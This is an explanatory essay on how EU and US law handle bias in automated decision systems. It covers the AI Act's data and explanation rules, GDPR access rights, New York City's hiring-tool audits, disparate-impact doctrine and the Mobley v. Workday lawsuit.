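The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets its main requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists some of these, including systems used to choose job candidates, assess creditworthiness or decide on public benefits. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires their training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system will assess.

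The article gives no figure for "sufficiently", and what counts as sufficient depends on the system's intended purpose. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, whose training data included only 52 cases of people under 27, would be hard to defend under any reading of the word.

Article 10 also covers faults that a representative sample would not fix. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure, so the makers of the American hospital software would have had to write down that they were using cost as a stand-in for need. However, a developer can write down a bad assumption without noticing that it is bad. Developers must also look for likely biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happened in Rotterdam.

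These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and so are new copies of those systems if the design stays the same. A bank could therefore keep using a credit model from 2026 for years without showing that its data was representative. But high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

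Even then, an applicant will not be able to inspect the data. Developers have to document their compliance for regulators, not for the public. National bodies that enforce equality law can request the documents from the regulator responsible for AI products. That regulator must obtain them from the company if necessary. The applicant would have to persuade one of the equality bodies to take up her case.

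### Privacy rules and the need for group data

An outcome test for ethnic bias needs data on people's ethnicity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organizations from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health and a few other sensitive traits unless an exception applies. This protects people from having such information used against them, but it also discourages organizations from checking how they treat minorities, as Riksrevisionen found at Swedish agencies. The GDPR's list does not include sex, age or nationality, which may help explain why the Swedish and Dutch tests compared groups by these traits rather than ethnicity.

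The AI Act originally made an exception only for developers of high-risk systems who needed sensitive data to find and correct bias. The 2026 regulation moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. Unlike the duties in Article 10, the exception is already available. The conditions are strict:

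- The organization must be unable to do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data.
- It must secure the data and record who has access to it.
- It may not pass the data to anyone else or let them see it.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

The ban on sharing prevents the simplest kind of independent audit, in which an outsider receives the records and analyses them. An organization could still run the outsider's tests itself and return only the totals, as Amsterdam did.

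The deletion rule may cause more trouble, because bias can return after a correction, as it did in Amsterdam's pilot. An agency that deleted its ethnicity data after one good result would have to collect it again to detect that the bias had returned.

National Law Review reports that in January 2026 Europe's data protection authorities recommended limiting the exception to cases of strict necessity, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. The final text does require strict necessity. The authorities' caution is reasonable, because someone could use the same data that reveals whether an agency mistreats a minority to find members of that minority. The extended exception allows organizations to look for bias but expressly does not oblige them to. Until Article 10 takes effect, even developers of high-risk systems have no duty under the AI Act to look for it.

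### The woman refused a €10 phone contract

The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice considered this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy.

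Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency had already told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it replied that trade secrecy protected anything more. It had also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

The court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation isn't enough. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. In an invented example, the agency could tell CK that she would have passed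 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

A company that claims trade secrecy must now show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also went against an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, because national law cannot decide the outcome in advance. Eric Loomis had no comparable way to get the COMPAS formula examined.

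CK may still have to take the agency's explanation partly on trust. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. But both information about other people and trade secrets go to the authority or court first.

The larger limitation for an applicant trying to prove group bias is that the right covers only the decision about her. If the agency used sex as an input, a truthful answer about how different data would change her score could reveal that. If it used a proxy such as postcode, the answer would not show how the rule treats different ethnic groups. She could combine her explanation with those of many other applicants, but she would need to find them.

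### A second right to reasons, on paper

The AI Act adds a right of its own. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask an organization to explain what part a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the systems in Annex III except those for critical infrastructure, and applies only where EU law does not already provide it. It could help applicants whose cases an official decided with advice from a system, since the GDPR's right is tied to automated decisions. (The SCHUFA ruling narrowed that gap for credit scores.)

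The European consumer organization BEUC campaigned for consumers' right to an explanation of AI decisions. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that without explanations, people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions and companies escape adequate scrutiny.

It is doubtful that anyone can use the right today. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026. The amendments did not give Article 86 a later date, but they did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An organization could therefore argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that the right covers no systems before then. The exemption for older systems could also limit the right after that date.

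The GDPR may change too. A separate package of GDPR amendments was still awaiting approval when the 2026 regulation was published, according to *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a summary by the law firm Garrigues.

### What New York City's audits compute

New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires outcome statistics. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and must publish the results and notify candidates that the tools are in use.

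The main figure is an *impact ratio*. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of an adverse effect, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and still comply.

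For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can miss a large disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, then 8% of men and 2% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25.

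Auditors must compare people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law doesn't require a comparison by age or disability. The ratios also don't take qualifications into account, so they can't show whether the tool rejects qualified candidates from one group more often than from another.

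### Enforcing a duty that employers can hide from

Thomas DiNapoli, New York State's comptroller, audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published his findings that December. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had found one.

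The department had particular difficulty when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary from the comptroller's office that the blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. Without disclosure, applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them. An employer that ignores the law completely may therefore be harder to catch than one that publishes an incomplete audit. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves, at least initially, whether theirs do.

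Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so the weakness is mostly in detection. In 13 recommendations, the comptroller urged the department to look for violations itself. The New York City Council has since passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees.

### Liability for unequal results

A bad impact ratio doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination. American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race, from *disparate impact*, which means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than another without adequate justification. Disparate impact requires no proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognized it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where an employer's diploma and test requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and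 had not been shown to relate to job performance. Congress wrote it into federal employment law in 1991.

A claim under that law has three stages. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an effective, less discriminatory alternative.

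The federal government began to abandon disparate impact enforcement in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority and to eliminate the use of disparate impact as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace complaints, moved to close its remaining cases that rested only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organizations that receive federal money, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed removing its own. A president can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these claims themselves, but without help from the government's investigators and lawyers.

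The order's supporters argue that employers facing liability for unequal outcomes will protect themselves by considering race in their decisions, which violates the principle of treating people as individuals. They also object that groups can differ in relevant qualifications, so a disparity may have innocent causes. An employer can raise this in its defence, but proving that a practice is necessary costs money, and some employers may prefer to quietly balance their numbers.

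Defenders of disparate impact point out that requirements can exclude people needlessly without anyone intending it. This argument is particularly strong for trained models, which have no intentions and can learn a proxy their developers never noticed. The worker can also rely on outcome statistics without understanding the model. The final stage suits software well because a developer can train several versions and compare them, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with different labels.

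The doctrine may nevertheless protect people against models less well than its critics fear. A hiring model's score will usually correlate with the outcome it was trained to predict. If a court accepts that correlation as proof that the score is job-related, a model that accurately predicts managers' prejudiced ratings could pass. The worker would then have to challenge the outcome the model was trained to predict, so she would need to know what it was.

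### *Mobley v. Workday*: the claims

The most closely watched American test of these rules is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Other applicants have joined the suit.

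Workday's customers do the hiring, so the plaintiffs first had to explain why the software company could be liable. An early ruling let them argue that Workday acted as its customers' agent. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

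On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California allowed claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the plaintiffs had alleged a sufficient link to the state because Workday designs and runs its screening tools there. Miller (2026), in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, describes the surviving allegations as nationwide, so the ruling matters beyond California. State law also lets applicants bring claims that do not depend on federal enforcement policy.

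The judge also let a disability claim proceed from one plaintiff, who alleges that the tools screened her out using patterns of medical leave, treatment and recovery that reflected her asthma and history of cancer. HR Dive reports that the judge dismissed a race-based disparate impact claim and a claim that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools in its own hiring.

None of this establishes that the software is biased. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that when a company asks a judge to dismiss a claim, it argues that the claim would fail even if everything in the complaint were true. A judge who refuses to dismiss the claim has not decided whether the complaint is true.

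The age claims also face a dispute over whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can sue for disparate impact under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts have said they can't, but according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Lin ruled that they can and in July refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

### The November motion and the missing evidence

In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a *collective action*, in which people with similar claims can opt in to one lawsuit. More than 15,000 people opted in. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the collective, which would leave its members to sue individually. Workday also opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent much larger classes of applicants alleging discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is set for 9 March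 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday's filings, in which the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The case concerns three features. Two measure how well an application fits a job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the features using different training data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the collective action.

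The point about configuration is serious, because if one employer uses a feature to rank applicants and another leaves it switched off, their rejections don't show the effect of a single practice. But applicants can't see which features an employer used. To belong to the collective, they must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday and its customers hold the records that could show this.

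Workday has also tested its software for bias, but the plaintiffs can't use the results. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the test data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. One reason to protect such tests is that a company might test less if it had to hand every bad result to its opponents. But the ruling also keeps the best existing evidence on the central question secret, whichever side it favours. The plaintiffs can try to measure disparities themselves, but they would need applicants' traits, scores and outcomes from many employers.

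| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Do the tools disadvantage applicants by race, sex, age or disability? | Alleged; no court has decided |
| Did Workday act as its customers' agent? | Plausible enough to proceed; not proved |
| Did its AI score the 15,000 people in the collective? | Disputed |
| Did Workday test for bias? | Yes, but the test data is privileged |
| Can applicants bring disparate impact claims over age? | Yes, in Judge Lin's court; other courts disagree |

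Workday says its customers made the decisions, and those customers might in turn blame the software. Mills reports, however, that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.
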